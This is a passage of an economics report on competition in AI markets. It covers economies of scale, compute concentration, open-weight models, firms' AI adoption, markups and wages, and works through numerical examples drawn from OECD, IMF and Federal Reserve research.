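Market shares mean little for training data, because companies collect much of it for their own use and never sell it. Developers have so far relied mainly on public text and images. Gambacorta and Shreeti expect companies with data from their own users to gain an advantage as fresh public data become scarcer. Google, for example, changed its terms of service to allow AI training on data from Google Docs and Google Maps. Large companies can also buy firms that hold unusual data, or sign exclusive agreements with publishers and other data owners.

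The market for foundation models is more crowded. In January 2024 nine developers offered language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding. By April 2026 there were 47, with 453 models between them, according to the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a policy brief of June 2026. These counts include models that hardly anyone uses. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, counts only four substantial providers of closed models, which customers can use only through a service the developer controls. High training costs and limited access to compute keep most other developers from joining them.

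Entry is easiest in applications, because a start-up can rent a model and build a product on it. Even here, one product can dominate a narrow market. ChatGPT had 60 per cent of the chatbot market in 2024, before it faced much of its present competition. An established software company can also add an AI assistant to a package that customers already buy, so a start-up with a slightly better assistant has to persuade them to pay for a second product.

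### Fixed costs and economies of scale

Training a model costs the same whether a thousand people use it or a billion. If F is this fixed cost, c the marginal cost and Q the number of units sold, the average cost is:

AC = F / Q + c

Suppose training costs 1 billion dollars and each unit, such as a month's subscription, costs 1 dollar to serve. A developer that sells 100 million units has an average cost of 11 dollars per unit, of which 10 is for training and 1 is for serving. One that sells 1 billion has an average cost of 2 dollars. The larger developer could charge 5 dollars and make a profit of 3 billion dollars. At that price the smaller one would lose 600 million.

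The advantage of scale shrinks once a developer is large. At 2 billion units the average cost is 1.50 dollars, so a merger of two developers with 1 billion units each would save only 50 cents per unit. Such economies of scale make it hard for many small developers to survive, but several large ones can still coexist.

The number of firms depends on the fixed cost. If the next model costs 10 billion dollars to train, the average cost rises to 101 dollars for the small developer and 11 dollars for the large one. Spending on compute has grown quickly at the leading companies. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend 50 billion dollars on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Not all of this is a fixed cost, because it includes the compute used to answer customers' requests.

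Ordinary software costs almost nothing to copy, but an AI model uses chips and electricity to answer each of those requests. If serving a unit cost 20 dollars instead of 1, average costs in the first example would be 30 dollars for the smaller developer and 21 for the larger. The difference would still be 9 dollars per unit, but the smaller developer's average cost would be about 1.4 times the larger one's, instead of more than five times.

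Cheaper training methods also help smaller developers. Gambacorta and Shreeti mention DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that reportedly trained a model for much less than OpenAI spent on GPT-4. The effect may be temporary, since the largest companies can adopt the same methods and spend the savings on a bigger model.

### Data from users, network effects and switching costs

When users correct a model's mistakes, rate its answers and reveal which tasks it handles badly, the developer can use this information to train a better version. The better version then attracts more users. This feedback favours the firm with the most users, and a rival with equal funds cannot simply buy the same information.

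The advantage is limited if each addition of data helps less than the last. Suppose a model's error rate is 10 per cent after 1 million interactions and falls in inverse proportion to the square root of their number. It would be 1 per cent after 100 million interactions and 0.7 per cent after 200 million, so a late entrant with half the leader's data could come close to the leader's accuracy. Gambacorta and Shreeti expect the strength of the feedback to vary between applications. It is probably greatest where useful data are rare, as with records of how specialists carry out long tasks.

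A product has network effects if it becomes more useful as more people adopt it, even when nobody collects their data. For example, the more programmers use CUDA, the more code and advice they share, which makes Nvidia's chips more attractive to the next buyer. Chatbots have weaker network effects, because one person's chatbot works just as well if a colleague uses a different one.

Switching costs protect a supplier once it has a customer. Cloud companies charge egress fees for moving data out, and their software may not run elsewhere. For example, a hospital group might save 1 million dollars a year with a cheaper cloud provider but have to spend 3 million on transferring records and adapting its systems. On a two-year contract, the group would be 1 million dollars worse off if it moved. Its present provider can therefore charge more than a competitor without losing the group as a customer.

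Changing models is usually easier, especially for a business that sends text to a model and receives text back. It may become harder as companies give AI agents access to their internal systems. The OECD warns that security concerns could then raise switching costs and favour companies that sell AI and cybersecurity as one package.

### Companies that operate at several layers

A company can also use its position at one layer to strengthen its position at another. Gambacorta and Shreeti describe a "cloud-model-data loop", in which a company with its own cloud can train better models, the models attract users, and the users' data help to train the next models. Such a company can also favour its own products, for instance by giving its developers priority access to scarce chips.

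A BIS bulletin, *Global giants in the AI supply chain* (Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti, 2026), shows how common this has become by recording the layers at which each of the world's 20 largest AI firms was active. It counts a firm as active at a layer if the firm sold a product there or built one for its own use. The layers differ slightly from those of the 2025 paper, with "data tools" in place of training data.

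Nvidia, Apple, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft, Amazon and Meta operate in most or all of the five layers, as do the Chinese companies Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. The seven most valuable firms are all American and publicly listed, and together they are worth more than twice as much as the other 13. Chip suppliers such as TSMC and ASML are specialised. OpenAI and Anthropic are among the leading model developers but sell little in the chip and cloud layers.

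The economists also used language models to analyse the business descriptions filed each year by listed US companies. The American giants sold products at an average of two layers in the early 2000s and, more recently, at three to four.

The mapping is good evidence of breadth but does not measure market power. A firm present at a layer may sell most of that layer's output or only make a few chips for its own use. The valuations cover whole companies, so Apple's includes its phone business. Frost and colleagues also chose firms that are very large today. The sample leaves out companies that expanded into new layers and failed, and those that stayed specialised and shrank, so the trend may exaggerate how far expansion leads to success.

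Integration can also increase competition. Google's custom chips are among the few serious alternatives to Nvidia's, and Google could afford to develop them because its own services needed so many. Frost and colleagues accept that integration may lower costs and encourage innovation. But it also means that independent developers often have to buy from companies they compete with.

### Investments by cloud companies in model developers

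Large technology companies provided 67 per cent of the funding for generative AI start-ups in 2023, according to Gambacorta and Shreeti. In the latest period that Frost and colleagues studied, the large listed American technology companies took part in nearly 70 per cent of all deals involving AI models, compared with 33 per cent of those for applications and 15 per cent of those for chips and other computing hardware.

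These investments can increase competition by paying for compute that a start-up could not otherwise afford, which creates rivals to the investors' own models. They may also reduce competition by tying the start-up to one supplier. In 2025 Gambacorta and Shreeti reported that OpenAI had to rely exclusively on Microsoft's cloud and that Amazon's investment in Anthropic came with a similar condition.

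Those ties have since loosened. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI signed with Google in 2025 and Amazon in February 2026, and that Anthropic rents from Amazon, Google and CoreWeave. Anthropic has also agreed to pay up to 15 billion dollars a year for data-centre capacity from xAI, which develops competing models. Developers that need so much compute can hardly depend on a single supplier, and cloud companies compete for their business. But most of the alternatives are still hyperscalers, and many of the same companies own shares in the developers. A BIS study covered in PYMNTS's *BIS Warns That AI Debt Could Turn Boom to Bust* argues that such circular financing, in which suppliers fund their own customers, is also a risk to financial stability.

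### The IMF workshop on "winner-take-most" markets and regulation

In the IMF's workshop note of April 2026, Barhoumi and colleagues report from the discussions that economies of scale in compute and data can amplify "winner-take-most" dynamics, in which one or a few firms capture most of a market. Participants in the scenario exercise thought that high data and computing needs would create barriers to entry and concentrate the market for core AI services. They added that excessive concentration could dampen innovation.

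The economic logic is sound, but the note offers little evidence of its own beyond the chart of AI companies' revenue. It cites the economists Susan Athey and Fiona Scott Morton on the concentration of market power. In the workshop's scenario of rapid diffusion, economic power ends up with a few large AI firms, but this is part of the scenario's description rather than a forecast.

Barhoumi and colleagues also state that inadequate or too complex regulation may reinforce concentration, because dominant firms can absorb the cost of compliance. Workshop participants similarly said that rules for the most advanced models, such as audits and licences, could strengthen concentration if governments designed them badly.

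Compliance is another fixed cost. In the earlier example, audits costing 50 million dollars would add 50 cents per unit for the developer with 100 million units and 5 cents for the one with 1 billion. This 45-cent difference is small beside the 9-dollar difference from training costs. The same audits would matter more to an application start-up with 1 million customers, which would have to charge each customer 50 dollars to cover them. Governments can avoid much of the problem by applying the strictest rules only to the largest developers. The note does not estimate actual compliance costs, so it supports a warning about how regulation is designed but not a general case against regulation.

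### Rivalry among model developers

The best model has come from different companies over the years, and its price has not stayed high, which suggests that these forces are not decisive.

The OECD tracks what it calls the AI Economic Frontier, the best performance available at each price. Suppose model A scores 60 in tests and costs 10 dollars per million tokens (the word fragments developers use as a billing unit), model B scores 50 and costs 2 dollars, and model C scores 48 and costs 3 dollars. A and B are on the frontier, but C is not because B is better and cheaper. If a competitor then releases a model that scores 61 and costs 8 dollars, A drops off the frontier.

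Models stay on this frontier for only a few months. The number of developers that reach it has risen from two to eight in three years. They include large technology companies and specialised newcomers from the United States and China. The OECD nevertheless calls the market highly oligopolistic, meaning that a few large sellers dominate it.

The OECD's quality-adjusted price index for language models fell by nearly 80 per cent between January 2024 and April 2026, which is equivalent to prices roughly halving every year. Prices also fell for models used for coding and for agents.

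The frontier is based on test scores and list prices, not sales, and a developer can lose its technical lead while keeping its customers. The OECD acknowledges that data on market shares are difficult to obtain. The cost of using AI can also rise while the price per token falls, because agents use far more tokens for each task. If the price drops by 80 per cent and a task needs ten times as many tokens, the task costs twice as much. The customer may get much more for the money, but the most capable agents could still be too expensive for a small firm with a fixed budget.

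Open-weight models put further downward pressure on prices. Anyone can download them and run them on rented or purchased chips, so their developers cannot later raise the price for anyone who already has a copy. The best open-weight models are only a few months behind the best closed ones.

Using its own index of capabilities, Epoch AI finds that open models have lagged the leading ones by an average of four months since January 2026. *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis and puts the lag at almost 10 months in December 2024 and 2 to 3.5 months more recently.

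*How far behind are open models?* compares models on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions but by 8 to 10 months on tests with private ones. Developers can prepare their models for public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests are probably a better guide to performance on unfamiliar work. An estimate of 3 or 4 months may therefore be too low for some uses.

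A short lag limits what the leader can charge. Suppose a business can use an open-weight model to do work worth 100 dollars, and running the model costs 20 dollars, so the business gains 80 dollars. A closed model does the work better, making the result worth 115 dollars. The business will pay at most 35 dollars for the closed model, because at any higher price it would gain more from the open one.

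For work that only the newest models can do, no such limit exists until the open models catch up. Interconnects argues that closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible, which leaves open models in "perpetual catch-up". The leading firms can then charge high prices for their latest models for a few months at a time, while prices for older abilities collapse.

### Whether rivalry can last if chips and cloud stay concentrated

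Chipmakers and cloud companies can earn high profits even when model prices fall. If competition forces developers to charge only what it costs to run their models, those costs still include Nvidia's margin on the chips and the cloud company's margin on renting them out. Developers may then earn little, while much of the income goes to the more concentrated chip and cloud markets.

Open-weight models also need chips. Küsters and Kullas (2026), in *Competition at Risk in Generative AI Markets*, note the dramatic increase in the use of open-source models but still regard compute as the most significant bottleneck. Epoch AI reports that by May 2026 the hourly price of renting a GPU had risen by about 30 per cent that year. Such a rise hurts developers that rent all their compute more than it hurts those whose parent companies own their data centres.

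Compute could become scarcer for smaller developers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-supplied developers probably used less than half. As a deliberately simple illustration, it supposes that the top two start with 20 per cent and quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples. Their share after t years would be:

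S(t) = 20% × (4/3)ᵗ

This gives about 36 per cent after two years and 63 per cent after four. Growth at this rate would eventually require an enormous increase in chip production, so it may slow well before then. But even a smaller shift would leave less for everyone else.

There are reasons to expect some competition to survive. Nvidia has an interest in selling to many developers, because a single dominant developer could bargain down its prices or design its own chips. A cloud company without a leading model needs to offer other companies' models to keep its customers. Google has its own chips, cloud and models, so it at least can keep competing whatever the others decide.

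These incentives could change, because a cloud company whose own model improves has less reason to offer good terms to independent developers. The OECD also warns that developers may give selected partners early access to their most capable models, which would favour large incumbents in fields such as cybersecurity and finance. *Developments in Artificial Intelligence markets*, the 2025 OECD study behind the June brief, described the market as dynamic only "for the time being".

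Frost and colleagues cite research by Beraja and Buera on innovative industries, which often begin with intense competition to win the market. Many firms then leave, and the industry becomes more concentrated. The present rivalry among AI developers is as consistent with the first stage of that pattern as with a market that will stay open.

Competition among four or five developers with secure supplies of compute therefore looks more likely to last than a market of 47 developers. The prospects of open-weight developers are the hardest to judge. They have stayed close to the leaders so far, but they need continued access to chips and someone willing to pay for models that others can download for free.

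A short lead could also become harder to close if AI speeds up AI research, which the OECD lists among the forces that could make leadership last. If a developer's best internal model doubles the pace of its research, competitors without an equally good model will fall further behind each month, even if they have the same chips. An early sign would be a growing gap between open and closed models on private tests, along with fewer changes of leader on the OECD's frontier.

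## How using AI changes competition among the firms that adopt it

How AI changes competition among insurers or among retailers depends on which of them can use it. If only the largest can, AI may help them take customers from the rest, even when competition among developers keeps its price low.

### The case that large firms gain most

Houngbo warns in the ILO's 2026 report that firms with more data, capital and technical skill may adopt AI faster and leave small enterprises behind. He adds that market concentration is already evident in parts of the digital economy, but gives no figures in that passage.

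Other research supports the first step, that large firms adopt more. *Digital technology diffusion in the age of AI*, a 2026 OECD study by Calvino and colleagues, covers AI and four other technologies in 15 member countries. Larger firms used these technologies more, even within the same industry. Firms that used AI were also more productive than those that did not. Part of their lead reflected better-educated staff, stronger computing skills and earlier digital investment, so some of them would probably have been ahead without AI.

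Capital also seems to matter. Jaumotte and colleagues found that the listed US companies most likely to ask for new skills faced fewer financial constraints. Cyprus Mail's *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress* (2026) reports that in Europe, listed firms and those with venture capital are among the most advanced users of AI, while family-owned firms more often make limited use of it or none.

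The same European research finds that younger firms also lead in adoption, particularly those founded around or after late 2022, although new companies are usually small. A new company has no old software to replace and no established routines to change, so a small firm backed by investors may be better placed to adopt AI than a much larger family business.

### The case that small firms catch up

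Cheap general-purpose AI could give small firms abilities that previously only large firms could afford. An exporter with ten staff cannot employ a translator, a contract lawyer and a data analyst, who together might cost 250,000 dollars a year. A 5,000-dollar subscription that does part of their work lets the exporter enter markets it previously had to avoid. A large competitor that already employs such specialists saves some money but gains no new ability.

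In December 2023, Erik Brynjolfsson, one of the economists behind the Stanford payroll research, and Gabriel Unger described in the IMF's magazine, *Finance & Development*, how AI could either raise or lower industrial concentration. ChatGPT was then a year old, and there was little evidence to favour either outcome.

Small firms have since begun to use AI in large numbers. *Empowering SMEs in the age of AI* (Bianchini, Lasheras Sancho and Larraín Aylwin, 2026) reports from an OECD survey that adoption is increasing rapidly. Most of the businesses surveyed use off-the-shelf products, and some are trying more tailored applications, including AI agents. The sample is not representative, so it cannot show what share of all small firms use AI. Off-the-shelf products can help a small firm catch up with its competitors but will rarely put it ahead, because they can buy the same products.

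AI may also make it easier to enter a market. One example in an OECD note (2025) on competition in markets that use AI is credit scoring, which can help alternative lenders. A new lender without decades of customer records or a branch network could use AI to judge borrowers from other information and compete with banks.

Whether AI raises or lowers market concentration may depend on the kind of technical progress. *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?* (Firooz, Leduc and Liu, 2026) cites research by Mihet, Rishabh and Gomes on two earlier advances. Cheaper computing, for instance after Amazon launched its cloud service, favoured large firms with plenty of data, and concentration rose. Concentration fell with better ways of processing raw data, such as the transformer design behind today's language models, which helped smaller firms that used little AI.

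### The San Francisco Fed's model

Firooz and colleagues combine the two cases in one model. Their study is a working paper of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, part of the US central bank. It gives their own views, and they still describe it as an incomplete draft.

In the model, firms differ in productivity, and each makes a slightly different product. More productive firms have lower costs, so they sell more and employ more people.

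Larger firms also charge higher markups, because their customers react less to a price rise. If q is a firm's output relative to the economy's total and e is the percentage of sales it loses when it raises its price by 1 per cent, then with the paper's values:

e = 7.21 × q^(−0.24)

markup = e / (e − 1)

A firm with output q = 1 faces a price elasticity of demand, e, of 7.21, so its markup is 7.21 / 6.21, or about 1.16. The markup is about 1.20 at twice that output and about 1.13 at half of it.

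Each firm then decides whether to adopt AI. Adoption has a fixed cost, which stands for reorganising work, training staff and making data secure. A firm that pays it can use AI together with staff who have AI skills, and needs fewer other workers for the same output. It adopts if:

profit with AI − fixed cost > profit without AI

In the model, more productive firms pay a higher fixed cost to adopt AI, but their gain from it exceeds that cost. As a result, only firms above a certain level of productivity adopt AI.

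In the model, developers use data and energy to produce AI. The other firms generate data as they produce goods, and sell that data to the developers. Any developer that pays an entry cost can join the market, so the model has no equivalent of Nvidia or the largest cloud companies.

### Why concentration first rises and then falls

The fixed cost of adopting AI explains this. Suppose a large insurer handles 1 million claims a year and a small one handles 100,000. Adopting AI costs each insurer 500,000 dollars a year, however many claims it handles. The table shows what happens as AI gets cheaper and saves more on each claim.

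| Saving per claim | Claims needed to cover the fixed cost | Who adopts | Large insurer's cost advantage per claim from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | 250,000 | Large insurer | $2 |
| $4 | 125,000 | Large insurer | $4 |
| $6 | about 83,000 | Both | None |

When the saving rises from 2 to 4 dollars, the large insurer can cut its premiums further and take more customers from the small one. Firooz and colleagues call this the AI-usage channel, in which firms that already have AI use more of it and grow. When the saving reaches 6 dollars, the small insurer adopts AI too and can win customers back through what they call the AI-adoption channel. The usage channel outweighs the adoption channel while AI is expensive and few firms have it, but this reverses once many smaller firms can afford it.

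A lower fixed cost has a similar effect. If adoption cost 150,000 dollars instead of 500,000, the small insurer would adopt AI for a saving of only 2 dollars per claim. The large insurer's running costs would not change, since it has already adopted. In the paper's simulations, the first firms to respond to a lower fixed cost are among the largest, so concentration again rises at first.

Firooz and colleagues measure concentration by the share of sales that goes to the top 10 per cent of firms. This share peaks when about 15 per cent of firms use AI, and the top 1 per cent's share follows the same pattern.

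This result holds despite Houngbo's point about data. In the baseline, a firm's own data do not improve the AI it uses. When the economists let firms train AI on their own data, of which large firms have more, concentration is higher than in the baseline, but it still falls once AI has spread far enough.

The model offers less reassurance about small firms' survival because it compares one settled state of the economy with another and leaves out the years in between. It also keeps the number of firms fixed, so no firm goes bankrupt and no start-up enters. In practice, the small insurer may lose so many customers before AI becomes affordable that it closes or sells itself to the large one. Concentration would then stay high even after the price of AI had fallen.

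### Where the United States stands

About 18 per cent of US businesses used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, according to a Census Bureau survey cited by Firooz and colleagues. These businesses accounted for about 32 per cent of employment, which confirms that larger firms are more likely to adopt AI. Firooz and colleagues conclude that concentration should fall as AI spreads further, because adoption has already passed the 15 per cent at which concentration peaks.

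The economists chose the model's parameters to match several features of the US economy at once, and the match is not exact. In their calibrated model, 15.2 per cent of firms have AI rather than 18, which puts the United States almost exactly at the peak of the concentration curve. The curve is nearly flat there, so a modest increase in adoption would change concentration little. If the calibration is slightly off, concentration could still have some way to rise.

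Survey estimates of how many firms use AI vary widely. About 20 per cent of firms in the European Union used AI in 2025. But in a survey of senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia, about 70 per cent said their firms actively used it. To use 70 per cent as the target, the economists would have to recalibrate the model, and the peak might move.

It is also unclear which survey best matches the model's definition of adoption. A firm where one employee drafts emails with a chatbot may count as a user in the Census Bureau's survey, even though it has not reorganised its work and has paid almost no fixed cost. The OECD expects large productivity gains only if firms use AI in their core processes, develop new skills and reorganise, which may take time. If few firms have made these changes, the United States may still be on the rising side of the curve.

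If scarce chips or a dominant supplier caused a lasting increase in the price of AI, some smaller firms would no longer find AI worth its fixed cost. The calibration uses the relative price of GPUs as the price of AI. By this measure, the price has fallen by a factor of about 43 since 2010, an estimate that relies partly on extending an earlier trend to 2025.

### Why the average markup can rise while concentration falls

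In the model, the effect on markups depends on why AI spreads. When AI itself gets cheaper, the average markup keeps rising, even after concentration has begun to fall. When only the fixed cost of adoption falls, the average markup rises and then falls, much as concentration does.

Cheaper AI lowers the running costs of every firm that uses it. These firms pass on part of the saving in lower prices and keep the rest, so their markups go up. They also win sales from firms without AI, whose markups are lower. An invented industry shows how this can coincide with falling concentration:

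| Group of firms | Share of sales before | Markup before | Share of sales after | Markup after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest firms, already using AI | 40% | 1.30 | 39% | 1.29 |
| Medium-sized firms, new to AI | 20% | 1.15 | 30% | 1.22 |
| Small firms without AI | 40% | 1.10 | 31% | 1.09 |
| Average, weighted by sales | | 1.19 | | 1.21 |

The largest firms lose a little market share, so the paper's measure of concentration falls. The average markup still rises, because medium-sized firms take market share from small ones and can charge more as they grow. Anyone who looked only at the top firms' share would conclude that competition had increased.

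A lower fixed cost of AI mainly leads more firms to adopt it, and does not directly change the running costs of firms that already use it. The first to do so are large firms with high markups, which raise the average markup. Later adopters are smaller firms with lower markups, and the average falls as they gain sales.

Recent price data fit the first of these situations better. The price of language models of a given quality has fallen steeply since January 2024, as the previous section described. The fixed cost may have fallen too, since an off-the-shelf assistant requires less reorganisation than a custom-built system, but nobody has measured this nearly as well.

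In the paper's policy experiment, concentration and markups again move in opposite directions, as a subsidy of about 3 per cent of the revenue of firms that use AI lowers the top firms' share of sales but raises the average markup. This subsidy gives the largest gain in welfare, equivalent to 0.35 per cent of consumption. The model has a single household that earns all the wages and receives all the profits, so the welfare figure does not reflect any conflict between workers and shareholders.

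### US industries before and after 2019

Firooz and colleagues compare the model with data on listed US companies. They use the share of a firm's job advertisements that list AI skills as a sign of adoption, and group the firms into nearly 90 narrow industries. They examine whether concentration and markups grew more in industries where that share rose more.

From 2010 to 2018, concentration rose more where the AI share grew more. An increase in the AI share that was one standard deviation larger was associated with a rise of about 8 percentage points in the leading firm's share of sales and a Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) about 30 per cent higher. This confirms earlier work by Babina and colleagues. From 2019 to 2025, the rise in the leading firm's share was only 0.1 percentage points and the difference in the HHI was less than 1 per cent, and neither differed significantly from zero.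 The link with markups hardly weakened, from about 5 per cent in the first period to 4 per cent in the second.

These results are correlations. They match what the model predicts for a period in which AI spreads because it gets cheaper, and the economists did not calibrate the model to reproduce them. But the second period also includes the pandemic and the inflation that followed, both of which changed prices and market shares for reasons unrelated to AI.

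The data also leave out much of what small firms do. Most small firms are not listed on a stock exchange, and a firm that subscribes to an AI product may never advertise for AI skills. The sample is better suited to showing whether AI gives one large company an advantage over another.

The link with markups may partly reflect accounting. The economists calculate markups from the ratio of sales to the cost of goods sold, which usually excludes overheads such as office software. Suppose a firm has sales of 100 dollars and production costs of 80, a ratio of 1.25. If it replaces 10 dollars of production labour with an AI subscription that costs 8 dollars and counts as an overhead, the ratio rises to 100 / 70, or 1.43, but profit grows by only 2 dollars and the firm gains no power over its customers.

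### What the OECD finds for users and developers

The OECD's *Competition in the age of AI* (2026), by Calligaris and colleagues, uses several datasets on individual firms. It distinguishes firms that use AI from firms that develop it, and generative AI from older kinds, such as systems that forecast demand or detect fraud.

Firms that adopted non-generative AI did not show a significant increase in market power, which counts against the strongest version of Houngbo's argument, at least for this older technology. But a non-significant result does not prove there was no effect, and an efficient retailer can drive smaller shops out of business without raising its markup.

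The study finds that generative AI offers opportunities for smaller firms and advantages for firms with stronger existing capabilities. The evidence is descriptive and concerns firms' exposure to generative AI, not their use of it. The result can support both sides of the 2023 debate and does not show which effect is larger.

The clearest signs of market power are among the firms that develop AI. Markups grew faster at firms that patent AI, particularly in information and communication technology, the sector that sells it. Sales also tended to be more concentrated in industries where a few firms account for most AI innovation. Neither correlation establishes that AI was the cause. Firms with high markups have more money for research, so profits may lead to patents as well as result from them.

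The difference between users and developers may explain why the OECD finds no significant effect of adoption while AI is associated with higher markups in the US data. A company that advertises for AI specialists is often building its own systems, and many of the companies that recruit the most specialists are technology companies. The firms captured by the US measure may therefore be more like the OECD's patenting firms than like a hotel chain that subscribes to a chatbot. Separate US results for industries that mainly buy AI would test this explanation.

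### Buying other firms to obtain their skills

Firms that cannot hire enough specialists sometimes buy companies that employ them, a practice known as "acqui-hiring". Jaumotte and colleagues mention Google's purchase of DeepMind in 2014 and Apple's purchase of Turi in 2016, which the financial press attributed partly to a race for AI talent. They also cite research suggesting that limits on skilled immigration and non-compete agreements, which stop staff from leaving for a competitor, push firms towards acquisitions.

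An acquisition can weaken competition without changing any market share. For example, the largest of 30 insurers might buy a start-up whose 20 engineers supply claims software to all of them, then keep the software for itself. The HHI for insurance stays the same because the start-up sold no insurance, but the other 29 insurers lose the software and may not find engineers who can replace it.

To see how common this motive is, the IMF economists searched transcripts of US companies' investor calls from 2010 to 2024 for terms such as "talent acquisition" and "skills gap". These terms became much more common, with a marked increase around the pandemic. The economists then grouped acquirers by whether they had used such terms in the three years before a deal, and tracked their job advertisements afterwards.

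Acquirers that had talked about talent later asked for fewer new skills in their job advertisements, while the others showed no material change. This is consistent with the first group having obtained the skills through the acquisition, but there could be another cause. The search terms used to identify talk of talent also included "hiring freeze", and a company that has frozen hiring will advertise less whether or not it buys another company. Some mentions of labour shortages during the pandemic may also have concerned drivers or warehouse staff instead of AI specialists.

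The evidence that these deals increase innovation is weak. The main text of the IMF note states that patenting rises after them, but the note's more detailed analysis finds no statistically significant difference between the two groups. It also finds that the firms that talked about talent seemed more innovative before the deals.

Large companies frequently buy AI start-ups, as *Competition in the age of AI* also reports, although new start-ups continue to attract substantial venture capital. *Acquisitions and their effect on start-up innovation* (Berger, Calligaris and colleagues, 2025) examines purchases of start-ups in 60 countries from 2001 to 2021. The start-ups were highly innovative before the deal, and their technology was close to the buyer's. A buyer that understands the technology may be able to bring it to far more customers than the start-up could, but it may also have bought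 a firm that would have become its competitor. The IMF's results cannot show which happened, because they cover the buyer's job advertisements and patents but not what happens to the start-up's products and customers.

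## How market power in AI reaches prices and wages

An AI developer with market power mainly affects people who work elsewhere. For example, the price it charges an insurer helps determine whether the insurer replaces its clerks with AI and how much policyholders pay.

### Markups and labour's share of revenue

The simplest link between market power and pay is arithmetical. Suppose a firm uses only labour and capital, and doubling both doubles its output. These constant returns to scale make marginal cost equal to average cost, c. If the firm sells Q units with a markup of μ, its costs are cQ and its revenue is μcQ. If labour makes up a share s of costs, then:

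labour's share of revenue = (s × cQ) / (μ × cQ) = s / μ

If labour makes up 65 per cent of costs and the markup is 1.0, workers receive 65 per cent of revenue. If the markup rises to 1.2, they receive 65 / 1.2, or about 54 per cent. Capital costs account for another 29 per cent, and the remaining 17 per cent is profit above the cost of capital.

In this example, a product that cost 10 dollars, including 6.50 for labour, now sells for 12, while wages have not changed. Workers' pay therefore buys less, and some may lose their jobs because the firm sells fewer units at the higher price.

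The formula assumes that the firm cannot influence wages and that labour's share of costs stays the same when the markup changes. It also leaves out materials bought from other firms. It can mislead when returns to scale are not constant, because a firm with large fixed costs needs a markup just to break even.

Díez, Leigh and Tambunlertchai (2018), in *Global Market Power and its Macroeconomic Implications*, an IMF working paper, use the same relationship in reverse to estimate markups from company accounts:

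markup = output elasticity of an input × (sales / spending on that input)

The output elasticity is the percentage by which output grows when the firm uses 1 per cent more of an input. If labour's output elasticity is 0.65 and the firm spends 54 of every 100 dollars of sales on labour, the markup is 0.65 / 0.54, or about 1.2.

An AI developer's markup is a cost to the firms that buy its products. Suppose an insurer with no markup of its own spends 65 dollars on staff, 10 on AI and 25 on everything else for every 100 dollars of premiums. If the developer raises its price by half and the insurer passes this on, premiums rise to 105 dollars and the staff's share of premiums falls from 65 to about 62 per cent. The effect would be much larger if the insurer spent 40 of every 100 dollars on AI.

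### What the IMF found about markups before generative AI

Markups were rising long before generative AI. Díez and colleagues found that they increased by an average of 39 per cent among listed companies in advanced economies between 1980 and 2016. In a chapter of the IMF's April 2019 *World Economic Outlook*, Chen, Díez and colleagues (2019) studied more than 900,000 listed and unlisted firms in 27 countries. They found a smaller rise of nearly 8 per cent in advanced economies between 2000 and 2015, and almost none in the emerging economies.

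A small group of firms accounted for most of the increase. The 10 per cent of firms with the highest markups raised them by more than 30 per cent, while the rest raised theirs by 2 per cent. The high-markup firms were also more productive and relied more on patents, software and other intangible assets. Chen and colleagues therefore attributed the trend more to "winner-takes-most" competition than to weaker competition policy.

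When a firm's markup rose by 10 percentage points, labour's share of the firm's income fell by 0.3 points. On this estimate, higher markups explain at least 0.2 points of the roughly 2-point fall in labour's share across advanced economies over two decades. Their contribution may be larger, because the estimate leaves out the effect of sales moving from firms with a high labour share to firms with a low one, which was important in the United States.

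The measured effect is much smaller than the formula implies. If labour accounts for 65 per cent of costs, raising the markup from 1.28 to 1.38 should cut its share of revenue from about 51 to 47 per cent. Firms may have shared some of the extra profit with their staff, or the markup estimates may be too imprecise to show the full effect. Fixed costs are a less likely explanation, because the rise in markups hardly changed when the economists allowed for overheads.

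Chen and colleagues also found that higher markups on imported inputs reduced output. An emerging-economy industry whose imports equal 40 per cent of its value added produced 0.3 per cent less when all its foreign suppliers raised their markups by 10 points. This is evidence that a supplier's market power harms its customers, but the data end in 2015 and do not isolate AI.

### AI as an imported input

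*Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025) applies this idea to AI in a theoretical model. Barhoumi and colleagues cite the paper in the IMF's workshop note. In the model, a single foreign company sells AI to a country and sets the price. The country has two sectors, and in the main version neither can export.

In the model, only one of the two sectors can use AI. It contains many firms with slightly different products, and each firm either adopts AI or does not. A firm that adopts AI still needs some skilled workers but no unskilled workers, the model's term for those AI replaces. The displaced workers have to find work in the other sector, where each additional worker adds less to output than the one before, so their wages fall.

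Suppose the two sectors are insurance and care, and clerks are the workers AI replaces. As in the opening example, clerks cost an insurer 10 dollars per claim and AI costs 4 dollars to run. When every insurer has adopted AI and the former clerks compete for care jobs, their wage falls by 20 per cent. An insurer could now hire clerks for 8 dollars per claim, so some insurers would return to clerks if the AI company charged more. The AI company can therefore charge only 8 dollars, rather than almost 10.

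The company can also charge each firm an access fee, such as an annual licence. The higher this fee, the less it can charge per use before firms give up AI. Athey and Scott Morton call the highest combinations of the two fees that firms will accept the adoption frontier. A monopolist typically prices on this frontier, and in the November 2025 version of their paper they add that it typically uses both fees. If a regulator caps one fee, the company can raise the other.

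The effect on the country's real income is the product of three ratios:

W₁ / W₀ = (m₀ / m₁)^α × [F / (F + φ)]^(α / (σ − 1)) × (Y₁ / Y₀)

W is real income, m is marginal cost in the AI-using sector, and Y is national income measured against prices in the other sector. The subscripts 0 and 1 mean without and with AI. φ is the access fee, F is a firm's other fixed cost, α is the share of spending that goes to the AI-using sector, and σ measures how readily customers switch between its firms. The middle ratio measures the loss of variety when the access fee reduces the number of firms.

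Suppose α is 0.3, σ is 4, AI lowers marginal cost by 20 per cent, and the access fee is a quarter of a firm's other fixed costs. The first ratio is about 1.07 and the second about 0.98. If fees going abroad and lower earnings for displaced workers reduce Y by 3 per cent, the country is still 1.4 per cent better off. If they reduce Y by 6 per cent, the country is 1.7 per cent worse off, even though insurance costs less to produce.

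### When displaced workers lose twice

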